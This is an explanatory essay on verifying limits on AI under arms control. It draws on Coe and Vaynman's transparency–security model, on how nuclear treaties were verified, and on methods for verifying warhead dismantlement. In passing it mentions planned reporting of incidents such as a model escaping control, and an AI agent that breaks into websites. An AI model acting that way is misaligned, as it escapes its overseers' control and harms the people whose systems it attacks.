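# Would verifying limits on AI expose algorithmic secrets? Know-how and hardware counts in AI arms control

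## What would an AI cap limit, and why can checking it endanger the state being checked?

Verification of limits on AI is the problem of how one state can check that another is keeping to an agreed ceiling on its AI systems. It is a branch of arms control, in which rival states agree to build fewer weapons, or none of a certain kind, and then look for a way to check whether the other side is complying. The state that must show compliance is the prover, and the state that checks is the verifier. In a treaty between rivals, each state would usually be both.

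Limits on AI are awkward to verify because a close look at a rival's best system can teach the inspector how to build one. An engineer who reads a leading AI laboratory's code and training notes might learn enough to build a better model, whereas counting battleships in a dockyard does not teach an inspector how to improve on them. Much of the risk therefore depends on which feature of AI an agreement limits, how close an inspector must get to check it, and what else the inspector can see from there.

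### What an inspector could see

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers. During training, computers repeatedly adjust a model's numbers until it does well on the data and tasks its developers give it.

Chips are the least detailed evidence of this work. Developers train advanced models on specialised chips, which they install by the thousand in data centres with heavy power lines and cooling equipment. An inspector who counts the chips learns how much computing a state could do, but almost nothing about how well the state uses that capacity.

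Computation records log which chips worked on which job and for how long. From them an inspector can estimate compute, the amount of calculation that went into a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For example, ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that rate for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Detailed logs may reveal more than this total, because the way the work is spread over time and across chips offers hints about what is running on them.

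Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model, given suitable software and hardware, so an inspector with access to the weights has access to the finished product. The code and architecture (the model's components, their sizes and how they connect) show how the model works. The training recipe is how developers made it: the mix of data, the training schedule, the objectives, and the reinforcement-learning methods that reward the model for good answers.

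Algorithmic know-how is the knowledge that gets more capability from the same hardware. It consists of a model's architecture, its training recipe, and the engineering methods that keep thousands of chips usefully busy. Effective compute is a convenient measure of its worth, calculated as physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year or a rival. A laboratory whose methods need half the computation for the same result has, in effect, twice the chips. A rival that learns those methods during an inspection effectively doubles its own stock without buying more.

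### Four things a cap could limit

The simplest agreement would limit the number of chips that a state and its companies hold. Another would limit the computation used in any single training run, so a state could own a million chips but could not use them all to train one model for months. Both are compute caps, but they require different evidence. An inspector checking the first limit needs to know what chips exist, while one checking the second needs records of what the chips have been doing and some reason to believe those records.

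A capability cap limits what a model may be able to do, whatever hardware produced it. For example, states might ban models that can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help. To check such a ban, someone has to test the model or trust someone else's test.

States could also limit kinds of research, for example by forbidding work on AI systems that design their own successors. Such work leaves traces mainly in code, notes and what researchers tell each other, and some of it may need few chips.

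Any of these limits can be set as a parity ratio or a freeze. A parity ratio fixes one side's allowance as a proportion of the other's, equal or not. A freeze holds each side at the level it had reached on an agreed date. If the limit counts chips, neither guarantees equal strength, because a chip count leaves out know-how. If two states have the same number of chips but one has methods that are twice as efficient, that state has twice the effective compute. Its lead lasts only while its methods stay secret, so it has a particular reason to dislike inspectors.

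### Where Washington and Beijing stand

By late November 2026, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, had announced no agreement that limits AI and lets either side check the limit. They had only promised to talk and to warn each other.

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. President Xi Jinping was in Washington on a state visit that week. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. According to *Urgent* (2026), from China's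 state news agency Xinhua, the governments did announce a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with its next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

聯合新聞網 reported that both sides had confirmed November 27 as the date for that round. A caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri that appeared on the 24th, still described the dialogue as upcoming. Nothing published so far confirms that the delegations met on the 27th, and no outcome is known.

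The presidents themselves met in Shenzhen on the 19th of that month and reached one understanding that bears on AI. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Neither government mentioned this in its written statements, as the US broadcaster Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is President Trump's preferred name for AI.) Nor has either government explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out. Monitoring would be hard because the rule concerns how a commander uses a system in the moment and doesn't limit the system itself. The dispute over AI chips and export controls continued, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in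 Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The plans for the dialogue contain no cap either. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. A Chinese commentary on the agenda, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed a shared system for grading risks, rules for reporting incidents such as a model escaping control, and a greater say for China and other countries in AI governance. The Straits Times also quoted Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, who called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

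Yet even the modest incident channel has a secrecy problem. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be likely to trigger a notification. He thought the channel would last only if the two sides found a way to protect sensitive information. A useful account of why the agent did this might well include how its developer trained it, and an inspection can reveal much more than a telephone call between governments.

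### Enough monitoring, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) worked out the general form of this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, before anyone was negotiating about AI. Arms are expensive, and two rivals who both arm often end up roughly where they started, but poorer. Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals so seldom make a deal to avoid the expense when both would gain from it.

Coe and Vaynman think the usual answer, fear of cheating, is incomplete. A state that wants to prove it is not cheating can let the other side inspect anywhere in its territory, and if inspectors will spot a violation at once, neither side has to trust the other. They argue that the real obstacle is what else inspectors see while looking for forbidden weapons, such as the layout of a base, the condition of the army, or the weak points of a government. They call the resulting tension the transparency–security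 trade-off. Monitoring must show enough to assure one state that the other complies, without giving the monitoring state too large an advantage.

In their model, state A monitors state B, which might arm. In each period the two states divide a disputed stake, and B decides whether to open itself to inspection and whether to pay for an attempt to arm. At any point A can stop bargaining and take a costly step against B, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up. Coe and Vaynman treat these as one option because they all serve to preserve A's power relative to B's. The build-up is the most relevant form for AI, because a state that learns a rival's training recipe can use it to train a stronger model at home.

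A and B can strike what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, which needs no inspectors, if A's national technical means (satellites, intercepted communications and other tools that it uses without B's help) catch cheating reliably enough. The reliability needed depends on how tempting it is to cheat. If those tools aren't reliable enough, B has to let A see more, and the deal must meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that the chance of detection must be high enough to deter B from arming in secret. The security requirement is that A must not learn so much that it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal.

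Counterintuitively, if inspections revealed only whether B was complying, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat and however slow A's response. With perfect monitoring, B would do no better by cheating than it would have done without a deal, and a deal would save both sides the cost of the race. On this reasoning, a very dangerous technology is no harder to control than a mild one, but only if inspectors can check compliance without learning anything else, which is a demanding condition.

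Coe and Vaynman add another odd consequence in the online appendix to their article. When there is no deal, B refuses to admit inspectors because it wants to protect its position in a possible conflict, not because it wants to hide its arming, which A already assumes. Such a refusal is therefore poor evidence of guilt.

### The security condition, with numbers

The security requirement comes down to one inequality:

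1 + δW_oA − k + δ[λW_nB + (1 − λ)V_cB] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The capital letter at the end of a symbol shows whose value it is, A's or B's. The small letter shows B's condition: o for open to inspection, c for closed, n for newly armed. The numbers in the table are illustrative and do not come from the article.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight that a state gives to the next period relative to this one | 0.9 |
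| 1/(1 − δ) | Value of the whole stake, summed over all periods | 10 |
| k | What one attempt to arm costs B | 0.1 |
| λ | Chance that one attempt succeeds | 0.1 |
| W_nB | Value of conflict to B once it is newly armed | 6 |
| V_cB | What B can expect with no deal, closed and not yet armed | 4 |
| W_cA | Value of conflict to A while B is closed | 5 |
| W_oA | Value of conflict to A while B is open | to find |

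"Conflict" covers an arms race as well as a war. The stake is worth 1 each year, but each year's share counts for only 0.9 as much as the previous year's, so the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

The left side of the inequality is what the two states could get by breaking the deal. State A can wait one period, until B has let inspectors in, and then attack or race using what A's inspectors have learned. That option is worth δW_oA today. State B can refuse inspections and try to arm, which reduces its payoff by k now. In the next period, B gets W_nB if it has succeeded, which happens with probability λ, and returns to V_cB if it has failed. The remaining term, 1, is the current period's stake, which the two states have already divided by the time either can break the deal.

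A deal has to give each side at least as much as it would get by walking out. If what the two sides would get by walking out adds up to more than the total being divided, no division can satisfy both.

B's exit is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 4) = 3.68. Adding the current period's 1 gives 4.68, which leaves 5.32 of the 10 for δW_oA. Since δ is 0.9, W_oA can be at most about 5.91. Conflict is worth 5 to state A without inspections, so inspections may add at most 0.91. If inspectors bring home knowledge worth 0.5, the deal can survive. If they bring home knowledge worth 1.2, the left side comes to 10.26, which is more than 10. B can foresee this, so it never lets them in.

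The transparency requirement has an inequality of its own. Coe and Vaynman compare what B hopes to gain from a secret attempt to arm with what it stands to lose if A finds out:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W_nB − V_cB)

τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt during the period in which B makes it, and S is the surplus, the total that the two sides save by having a deal. This form applies to inspections that give nothing away; otherwise, the punishment values change. The right side is B's temptation, −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.08. With these numbers, A would tolerate B's arming programme if there were no deal, so the surplus is the expected cost of that programme, about 0.53. The inequality holds once τ reaches about 8 per cent per period, so inspections that catch one attempt in ten would be enough, but satellites that catch one in twenty would not.

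If B arms faster, so that each attempt succeeds with chance 0.2 instead of 0.1, and all else stays the same, the detection rate needed for a deal rises from about 8 per cent to about 76 per cent. The ceiling on W_oA also drops, from 5.91 to 5.71, so inspections must detect arming far more often but are allowed to reveal less. The exact figures apply only to this example, but the direction of the change matters for AI because a new training method can change what a laboratory can build without any new factory.

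Some of the simplifications in Coe and Vaynman's model fit AI less well than they fit missiles. They assume that everyone knows once B has armed, because B gains bargaining power by showing its new strength. But a state whose AI can find holes in a rival's computer networks would have good reason to keep quiet, since the rival could close them. Coe and Vaynman also leave out false alarms because they argue that a modest rate would not change the results, though they accept that a high rate makes any deal harder to keep. Leaving them out seems reasonable for a chip count, but less clearly so for a test of what an AI system can do, since such a test can be wrong in either direction. The one-sided set-up, in which one state arms and another watches, is less of a concern because Coe and Vaynman report similar results when both states can arm and both accept monitoring.

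### What lies next to the thing being counted

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the physical nature of what is being limited. Small items that a state can make quickly, at many sites, or under cover of civilian work require more intrusive inspection for the same confidence. The severity also depends on what Coe and Vaynman call "colocated" secrets, those that happen to sit in the same buildings or with the same people as the limited capability. They compare a ban on making fissile material, the explosive ingredient of nuclear weapons, with a ban on building bombs from it. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without entering other defence sites. Bomb assembly is a small job that a state could do at any of many military bases and pass off as conventional explosives testing, so inspectors would have to visit all those bases.

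Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their starkest case. To confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up his weapons of mass destruction, inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the Special Security Office, which both concealed the weapons programmes and guarded his life. At the time, the United States was trying to bring him down, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to these sites. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003.

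The great powers faced a milder version of this problem between the world wars. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and newspapers could follow the work. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, because conscripts and civilian aircraft could be put to military use at short notice. Britain refused to accept inspectors, partly for fear that they would discover what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning how far its stocks of war material had run down.

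The interwar evidence is strong on motive, because British officials wrote down at the time why they did not want inspectors. The Iraqi evidence includes captured recordings in which Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime, but no archive can settle whether full access would have prevented the war. Coe and Vaynman also point out that the arms races they examine, including the Cold War, make up almost 40 per cent of all the world's arming over two centuries. That figure measures the importance of the cases rather than the share of failed negotiations that the trade-off explains, which they describe only as "a substantial portion". The negotiators of the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles reduced the trade-off by redesigning the inspections, and an outside monitor who reported only whether each side was complying could in principle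 remove it, if both sides trusted the monitor.

AI caps fall at different points on this scale. A limit on chip stocks resembles the ban on fissile material, because both involve large sites that are slow to build. A limit on kinds of research looks more like the ban on bomb assembly, because the forbidden work can pass for ordinary software development. The chips also serve banks, film studios and armies, much as the aircraft factories of the 1920s served both airlines and air forces.

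The comparison fits less well for colocated secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safest where civilian firms own the sites and play no part in national security. Private companies own many of the largest AI data centres, so by that test the trade-off should be mild. But the firms' trade secrets are exactly what a rival state would want. The chips an inspector would count hold a model's weights in memory while it runs, and the training code is on the same machines. In the formal model, whatever an inspector learns there adds to W_oA directly, because it strengthens A's own programme, whereas what an inspector could learn in a palace or a depot mostly made B easier to attack.

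The model also doesn't account for knowledge that a rival keeps after inspections end. In the model, state B can stop the inspections, and from then on conflict is worth W_cA to state A, as if they had never happened. That is reasonable for the position of a guard post, which B can move. But a rival that has understood a training method can keep using it, so B would have to weigh the method's whole future value before allowing even one inspection.

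## How did nuclear treaties count missiles without exposing their designs?

A missile's design, like an algorithmic secret, is knowledge that a rival can keep after its inspectors have gone home. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union began limiting their nuclear missiles by treaty in 1972, and from 1988 each admitted the other's inspectors to its missile bases. The counts gave away few design secrets because negotiators chose carefully what to count and spent years deciding what inspectors would not see. When they could find no safe way to count something, they left it out or went without a treaty.

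### Silos that satellites could count

The United States and the Soviet Union worried about what inspectors might learn long before they admitted any. In 1951 the CIA estimated which country would gain more from checking a proposed census of each side's armed forces, according to a declassified report cited by Coe and Vaynman. The agency expected the Soviet Union to gain heavily from detailed inspection of atomic research, where it thought Soviet intelligence was weak, and the United States to gain more from a general look around a closed society. The Soviet Union refused compulsory inspections under a nuclear test ban because it regarded them as espionage. But in 1959 it accepted inspectors in Antarctica, where they would come nowhere near a Soviet military base.

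In 1964 the United States proposed freezing American and Soviet missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing numbers, with inspectors to check. The Soviet Union refused, and the freeze never took effect. American officials also had private doubts, because some of the checks would have involved reentry vehicles, the cone-shaped shells that carry warheads down through the atmosphere. Inspectors might have learned about American warheads and the devices that help warheads get past missile defences. The officials concluded that they did not want such inspections at home, but that without them they could not tell whether the Soviet Union was complying.

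Eight years later, SALT I (named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) limited some of the same forces without inspectors. Reconnaissance satellites made this possible. A missile silo is a concrete shaft with a heavy lid. It takes months to build and stays where it is, so satellites will photograph it sooner or later. The freeze would have capped missiles, but satellites could not reliably see those, so the negotiators capped launchers instead, meaning silos and the missile tubes on submarines.

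This protected missile designs well, since no inspector came near a missile, but it couldn't show how many warheads each missile carried. A silo looks the same from above whether its missile carries one warhead or ten, and both countries were learning to fit several warheads to one missile. SALT I put no limit on warheads, and both countries went on adding them.

### Mobile missiles and the factory gate

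Satellites alone could not verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet SS-20 and the American Pershing II travelled on mobile launchers, which crews could move at night and hide under a roof. Inspectors therefore had to watch the existing missiles being destroyed and check that factories were not making more.

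In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, which would have given inspectors almost unrestricted access to any site connected with missiles. Soviet officials believed that inspectors would use this access to study weapons the treaty did not ban. The Americans were slower to see the danger to themselves, perhaps because they did not expect the Soviets to agree. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe at home, confident that the Soviet Union would refuse and look bad for refusing.

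Once a treaty looked likely, officials in Washington had to consider that Soviet inspectors might get near American stealth technology, advanced radars and military production lines. They nicknamed the inspection proposal "Fruit Loops" because it would have let the Soviet Union ask to inspect a Kellogg's cereal plant. The CIA advised dropping on-site inspections altogether.

One Soviet factory had built the banned SS-20 and would go on building the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The two looked alike from outside, and their first stages were identical. Inspectors could have told them apart by opening every missile that left the plant, but they would also have learned a great deal about the SS-25. Neither government would have accepted such inspections at its own factories.

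The second stages, however, had different dimensions. American engineers designed a gate sensor that used a type of X-ray to measure the missile's second stage inside its sealed canister. If the dimensions matched the SS-25, the missile could leave, and the inspectors learned little more than that it was not an SS-20.

The solution took years to prepare. In late 1983, after the first round of talks had collapsed, the US Defense Department asked Sandia National Laboratories for ways to monitor factory gates. Sandia began work on specific designs in 1986 and built a full-scale demonstration site to test the equipment. American experts then had to explain the technology to Soviet experts, who had not developed it and had good reason to distrust it.

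Soviet leaders were meanwhile reconsidering how much they needed to hide. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, opposed inspections of conventional forces in Europe because they would expose how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions there were. The politicians outvoted him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that the resistance to inspections had mainly been an effort to hide weaknesses and inadequacies. By 1987 the Soviet side was offering more access than the Americans wanted. Its chief negotiator complained that the United States would send inspectors only to the factory gates, while the Soviet Union proposed to let them inside.

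Coe and Vaynman treat the new procedures and the Soviet change of mind as parts of one reassessment, after which both sides thought the transparency–security trade-off mild enough for a deal. It is hard to say how much each contributed. Much of the evidence for the Soviet change comes from memoirs whose writers had reasons to present the army's objections as self-serving, and some of the generous Soviet offers were probably bluffs. Still, American officials had been unable to tell the generals' fear of embarrassment from a fear of losing a military advantage, and only the second was a good reason to keep inspectors out.

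The treaty put the American monitoring post at the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant, west of the Urals, and a matching Soviet post at the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at its post, day and night, for up to 13 years. The United States had to accept in Utah whatever it asked for at Votkinsk, which limited its demands. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, wrote in his memoir that this reciprocity had at times looked like "a very expensive trade off". Less than a month before the signing, the main dispute was over verification, including which American sites the Soviet Union could not visit.

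The suspicion continued after the treaty came into force. Soviet officials later alleged that the American scanner, called CargoScan, took images several centimetres larger than agreed.

Both governments also accepted that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations. The US Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* defines a verifiable treaty as one that combines provisions that deter cheating, make it more complicated and expensive, or reveal it sooner. By this definition, verification does not have to catch every violation.

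### How inspectors counted warheads they could not see

After INF, the two countries limited long-range missiles with the START treaty of 1991 and New START of 2010. The treaties also limited warheads, so inspectors had to look at the front end of a missile, where the most sensitive objects were.

START made this easier by counting every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads. Inspectors only had to check that a missile did not carry more than that number. New START instead counted the warheads actually on each missile. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* describes this change as one of the treaty's main improvements. An inspection under New START went roughly as follows.

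Each country first declared its missiles, launchers and bombers to the other in a database that listed their types and locations, and it reported when it moved them. Each country used its own technology to put a unique identifier on every missile and bomber it owned. Inspectors could read the identifiers on many of the weapons at a site and compare them with the database.

The inspectors then landed at an agreed airport and had four hours to name the base they wanted to see. The base then had to stop moving the relevant items, so the hosts had little time to rearrange anything. At the base, the escorts declared how many reentry vehicles each deployed missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile to check.

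If the missile was in a silo, inspectors used a satellite navigation receiver to confirm they were at the right one. The hosts supplied the receiver and chose between the American GPS and the Russian GLONASS. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the reading had to match the declared position to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude. Twelve seconds of latitude is about 370 metres, usually close enough to identify a silo but too coarse to help anyone aim at it.

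The hosts covered the reentry vehicles before the inspectors looked at the front of the missile. The inspectors could count the covered shapes but could not examine their surfaces, exact contours or materials.

Under START, Russia used a cover over the front of the SS-25, and inspectors had to be sure that it did not hide extra reentry vehicles. The procedure for settling this is in the U.S. Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007), a statement for the commission that handled disputes under the treaty.

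Russia demonstrated its cover to American inspectors at a missile base in February 2006. They measured its length (229 centimetres), the outside diameters of its front and rear rings, and the narrowest opening in the rear ring (87 centimetres). At each later inspection, they were to measure the cover again before the hosts fitted it. A wire cable ran through every part of the rear ring so that nobody could take the ring apart, and the inspectors sealed the cable's ends. They also sealed a cord tied to the ring, and the cord's ends stayed visible while the cover was on the missile. The inspectors had 15 minutes to look. If the measurements were within 5 per cent of the earlier ones and the seals were intact, they recorded that they had "indirectly confirmed" the number of reentry vehicles.

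The two countries reached this arrangement more than twelve years after START came into force. It took them that long to agree on how inspectors could look at a covered object without learning too much about it or being fooled.

The last step was the radiation check. Suppose a missile's declaration lists three reentry vehicles and the inspectors see four covered objects. The escorts explain that the fourth is non-nuclear equipment. They can show this with a neutron detector, because the plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons. The detector counts neutrons for 5 to 150 seconds, and the inspectors compare the count with the normal background level. A count close to the background supports the declaration of three.

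The annex provides for this check only on objects the hosts have declared non-nuclear, so inspectors never pointed a detector at an acknowledged warhead. This made sense because the treaty limited the number of warheads. A country trying to appear under the limit might disguise a warhead as something else, but it would gain nothing by passing off an empty shell as a warhead. Inspectors therefore did not have to confirm that a declared warhead was real, a much harder task that becomes necessary when a treaty requires states to dismantle warheads.

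The annex also limited the tools inspectors could use. They could bring tape measures, torches, compasses, pocket calculators and tamper-proof seals, but could not use their own phones or other personal electronics at the site. If they wanted a photograph, an escort took it with the hosts' camera. The hosts could examine every instrument on arrival and impound any they thought could be used for another purpose. Before a country first brought in a model of radiation detector, it had to give the other side a sample, which that side could keep for up to 30 days before deciding whether to allow the model.

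New START was cheaper and simpler to verify than START, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, and critics thought it too weak. START had provided for twelve kinds of on-site inspection and exhibition, and the Heritage Foundation complained in *New START* that only two of the old treaty's verification provisions had survived relatively intact. Factory monitoring did weaken, because the American post at Votkinsk closed when START expired in December 2009 and New START did not restore it. At missile bases, however, the new inspections were more informative, since they showed how many warheads a particular missile carried.

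### The exception for flight tests

The two countries did exchange one kind of information about performance, telemetry from missile test flights. Telemetry is the set of measurements that a missile radios back about its acceleration, engines and other systems. Engineers use it to judge how well the missile works, and a rival could learn much the same from it.

START required each side to hand over nearly all of this data and, with some exceptions, forbade encryption. One reason was that START limited throw-weight, the load that a missile can deliver, and nobody can measure that from outside a silo. New START had no such limit, and neither side needed telemetry to check the limits it did have, so the treaty required much less of it. The two countries still exchanged data, mainly to build confidence, on an equal number of flights, at most five a year each, and each chose which of its own flights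 to share.

Telemetry is therefore a case where arms control did require data on performance. The need for this sensitive data depended on what the treaty limited. Once negotiators stopped limiting what a missile could carry, they could stop asking for most of the evidence about that capacity.

New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, so none of this is in operation now. Inspections had already stopped in March 2020 because of the Covid pandemic, and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. President Putin objected that Western governments wanted to inspect Russian bases while, he claimed, helping Ukraine attack them with drones. A host may reject even a carefully limited inspection if it believes the inspecting side is helping its enemy.

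### Why the counting worked

The treaties limited features that inspectors could see from outside and count, such as silos, canisters of a certain length and cones on the front of a missile. These counts were also a fair guide to the danger. Three warheads on one missile threaten roughly as much as three on another, so an inspector could report a useful number without knowing how any of them worked. Chip counts are a poorer guide, because equal numbers of chips can provide unequal capability.

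The treaties did reveal information that earlier governments had guarded. Each side learned where the other kept its missiles, how long and wide they were, and how many warheads a given missile carried on the day of an inspection. These facts matter in a war, but they would not have helped an engineer build a better missile.

Evidence that the inspections revealed nothing more is limited, because a government whose inspectors had learned a design secret would have had good reason to keep quiet about it. The best evidence is indirect. Both countries knew exactly what the procedures allowed and argued over centimetres, yet they renewed the arrangement in treaty after treaty.

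The record on catching cheats is easier to assess. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the missile treaties, the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the test bans. He found no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each group. These systems detected the few known attempts at serious violation, such as the development of a banned type of missile, though a violation that nobody has discovered would not appear in the record. Some weaker, earlier systems did worse. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who check that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, at first concentrated on sites that governments had declared. They repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite their visits.

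### Could AI verification become as manageable?

Baker argues that verifying limits on AI could work if governments and companies prepare in time. He considers only the training of AI models on very large numbers of specialised chips, checked through mechanisms built into the chips. He goes through the main difficulties such checks would face and counts each as manageable if some nuclear verification system succeeded despite one at least as bad.

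The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based, a precedent for the disclosures states might have to make about the location of their data centres. States also accepted the risk of having inspectors and their equipment at nuclear sites, though companies might dislike having them near sensitive machines. Baker's rough estimates put direct inspection costs at or below those that states already accept for nuclear materials, provided that the rules cover only large-scale computing in data centres. He concedes that governments may be less willing to pay for AI verification while they give it a low priority.

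The conclusion depends on two preparations. Engineers must develop affordable chip checks that protect the owner's data and cannot be used for spying or sabotage. Governments must also set up a first verification system, even an incomplete one, with legal powers to close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. Baker takes the second idea from nuclear history, where all the strongest systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles before applying them to long-range missiles, which mattered more.

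The case for starting early is convincing. Sandia received its request four years before the INF Treaty, and without that work the negotiators might have had no way to solve the SS-25 problem. But the argument depends mostly on the first preparation. Baker relies on research by Yonadav Shavit to suggest that privacy-preserving checks on chips may be technically feasible, and he says they need further development. The INF sensor worked because the permitted and banned missiles differed in a dimension that engineers could measure through a closed canister. Permitted and forbidden training runs may not differ in any way that inspectors could measure from the outside.

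Inspectors might have to do much more under an AI treaty than count hardware. Baker gives two examples of rules that they could not check by counting chips. One would stop the training of a large model once its ability to carry out cyberattacks reached a set level. The other would require developers to train models for autonomous weapons in ways that reduce unintended behaviour.

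## How have inspectors worked where the object itself was secret?

If what makes a training run forbidden is in its code, inspectors would face much the same problem as with a nuclear warhead in a sealed container, because the evidence they need is inside, next to the secrets. Missile inspectors could count covered cones, but inspectors under a treaty on dismantling warheads would have to confirm that a container declared to hold a warhead did hold one. Otherwise a state could hand over dummies for destruction and keep the real weapons.

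Mistakes would also matter more as arsenals shrank. In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) argue that overlooking a tenth of 4,000 warheads is much less serious than overlooking a tenth of 100. Once states had given up all their declared weapons, one or two hidden ones could be decisive.

Physicists have worked on this problem since the 1990s. Inspectors of civilian industry have had to work around a different kind of secret, the know-how that owners of uranium plants and chemical works were protecting.

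### What radiation gives away

The surest sign of a nuclear warhead is the plutonium or highly enriched uranium at its core. Both materials emit neutrons and gamma rays, which pass through a container's wall and reach a detector a few metres away. Each isotope (a variety of an element's atoms) emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the pattern of energies identifies the material and shows how pure it is. The number of gamma rays that arrive each second gives some idea of how much material there is.

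However, the radiation passes through the rest of the weapon on its way out. Metal, explosive and plastic absorb or deflect some of it, especially low-energy gamma rays. A physicist who knows what plutonium emits can compare that with what reaches the detector and infer something about the layers in between. A measurement detailed enough to identify a warhead with confidence is therefore likely to reveal part of its design, and the US government classifies such readings.

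The absorption can also help a cheat, who may be able to arrange other radioactive material behind shielding so that its radiation resembles a warhead's.

Inspectors can avoid these problems by tracking warheads without measuring them. In the schemes that Mayhew and colleagues describe, a state declares where its warheads are, and seals and sensors then show whether any container leaves the declared sites. Governments might accept this more readily because no instrument examines a weapon. But tracking shows only that the declared objects have stayed in the system, so it would not reveal that one was a dummy from the start.

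### A box with two lights

Researchers have developed two main kinds of test for the contents of a container. In an attribute test, the two sides agree on a short list of properties that a warhead must have, and equipment checks for them. From 1996 to 2002, Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on such equipment in the Trilateral Initiative. The equipment checked that plutonium was present, that there was at least a minimum mass of it, and that its isotope mix was within agreed limits.

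The host can exploit an attribute test because it knows exactly what will pass. Suppose the minimum is one kilogram of plutonium and the weapon contains four. The host could take out three kilograms and still pass. Tighter limits would make this harder, but inspectors would also learn more about the weapon.

A template test instead compares the object with a reference warhead. The equipment records a detailed radiation "fingerprint" of each and checks whether they match. The test can distinguish one type of warhead from another and detect missing material. But the fingerprint is far more sensitive information than a short list of attributes, and inspectors must have some other reason to believe the reference is a real warhead.

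For either test, engineers can put an information barrier between the detector and the inspector. The barrier analyses the secret reading and shows only a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail. The inspector then has to trust a machine that they are not allowed to open.

Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) uses two established terms for the resulting two-sided trust problem. Certification is the host's check that the device does not leak secrets. Authentication is the inspector's check that it works as designed and shows a genuine result. Each check can obstruct the other. An inspector would most like to take the device apart after the test, but by then it has processed classified data, so the host will generally refuse.

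In a workshop paper in the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), Alexander Glaser and his colleagues described how a host could tamper with a chip during design, manufacture, assembly or shipping. An inspector can defend against this by picking one circuit out of ten at the last moment and taking the others away to dismantle. This makes it risky to swap in a few rigged circuits, but the host could alter every chip so that it malfunctions only at a certain temperature or after a certain amount of ageing. Researchers had also shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing the trace impurities in its silicon, without altering the visible wiring. At the time, inspectors had no reliable way to find such changes.

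Britain and Norway developed a strong information barrier together between 2007 and 2015. Glaser's group acknowledged the achievement but doubted that a truly suspicious government would accept any such device.

### Comparing warheads without recording their shape

Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed an alternative, a measurement that never contains the secret. They outlined it for warheads in 2012 and published a developed form in *Nature* in 2014. They borrowed the idea from zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographers invented to show that a mathematical statement is true without revealing anything else. Some researchers now hope to apply these proofs to AI training.

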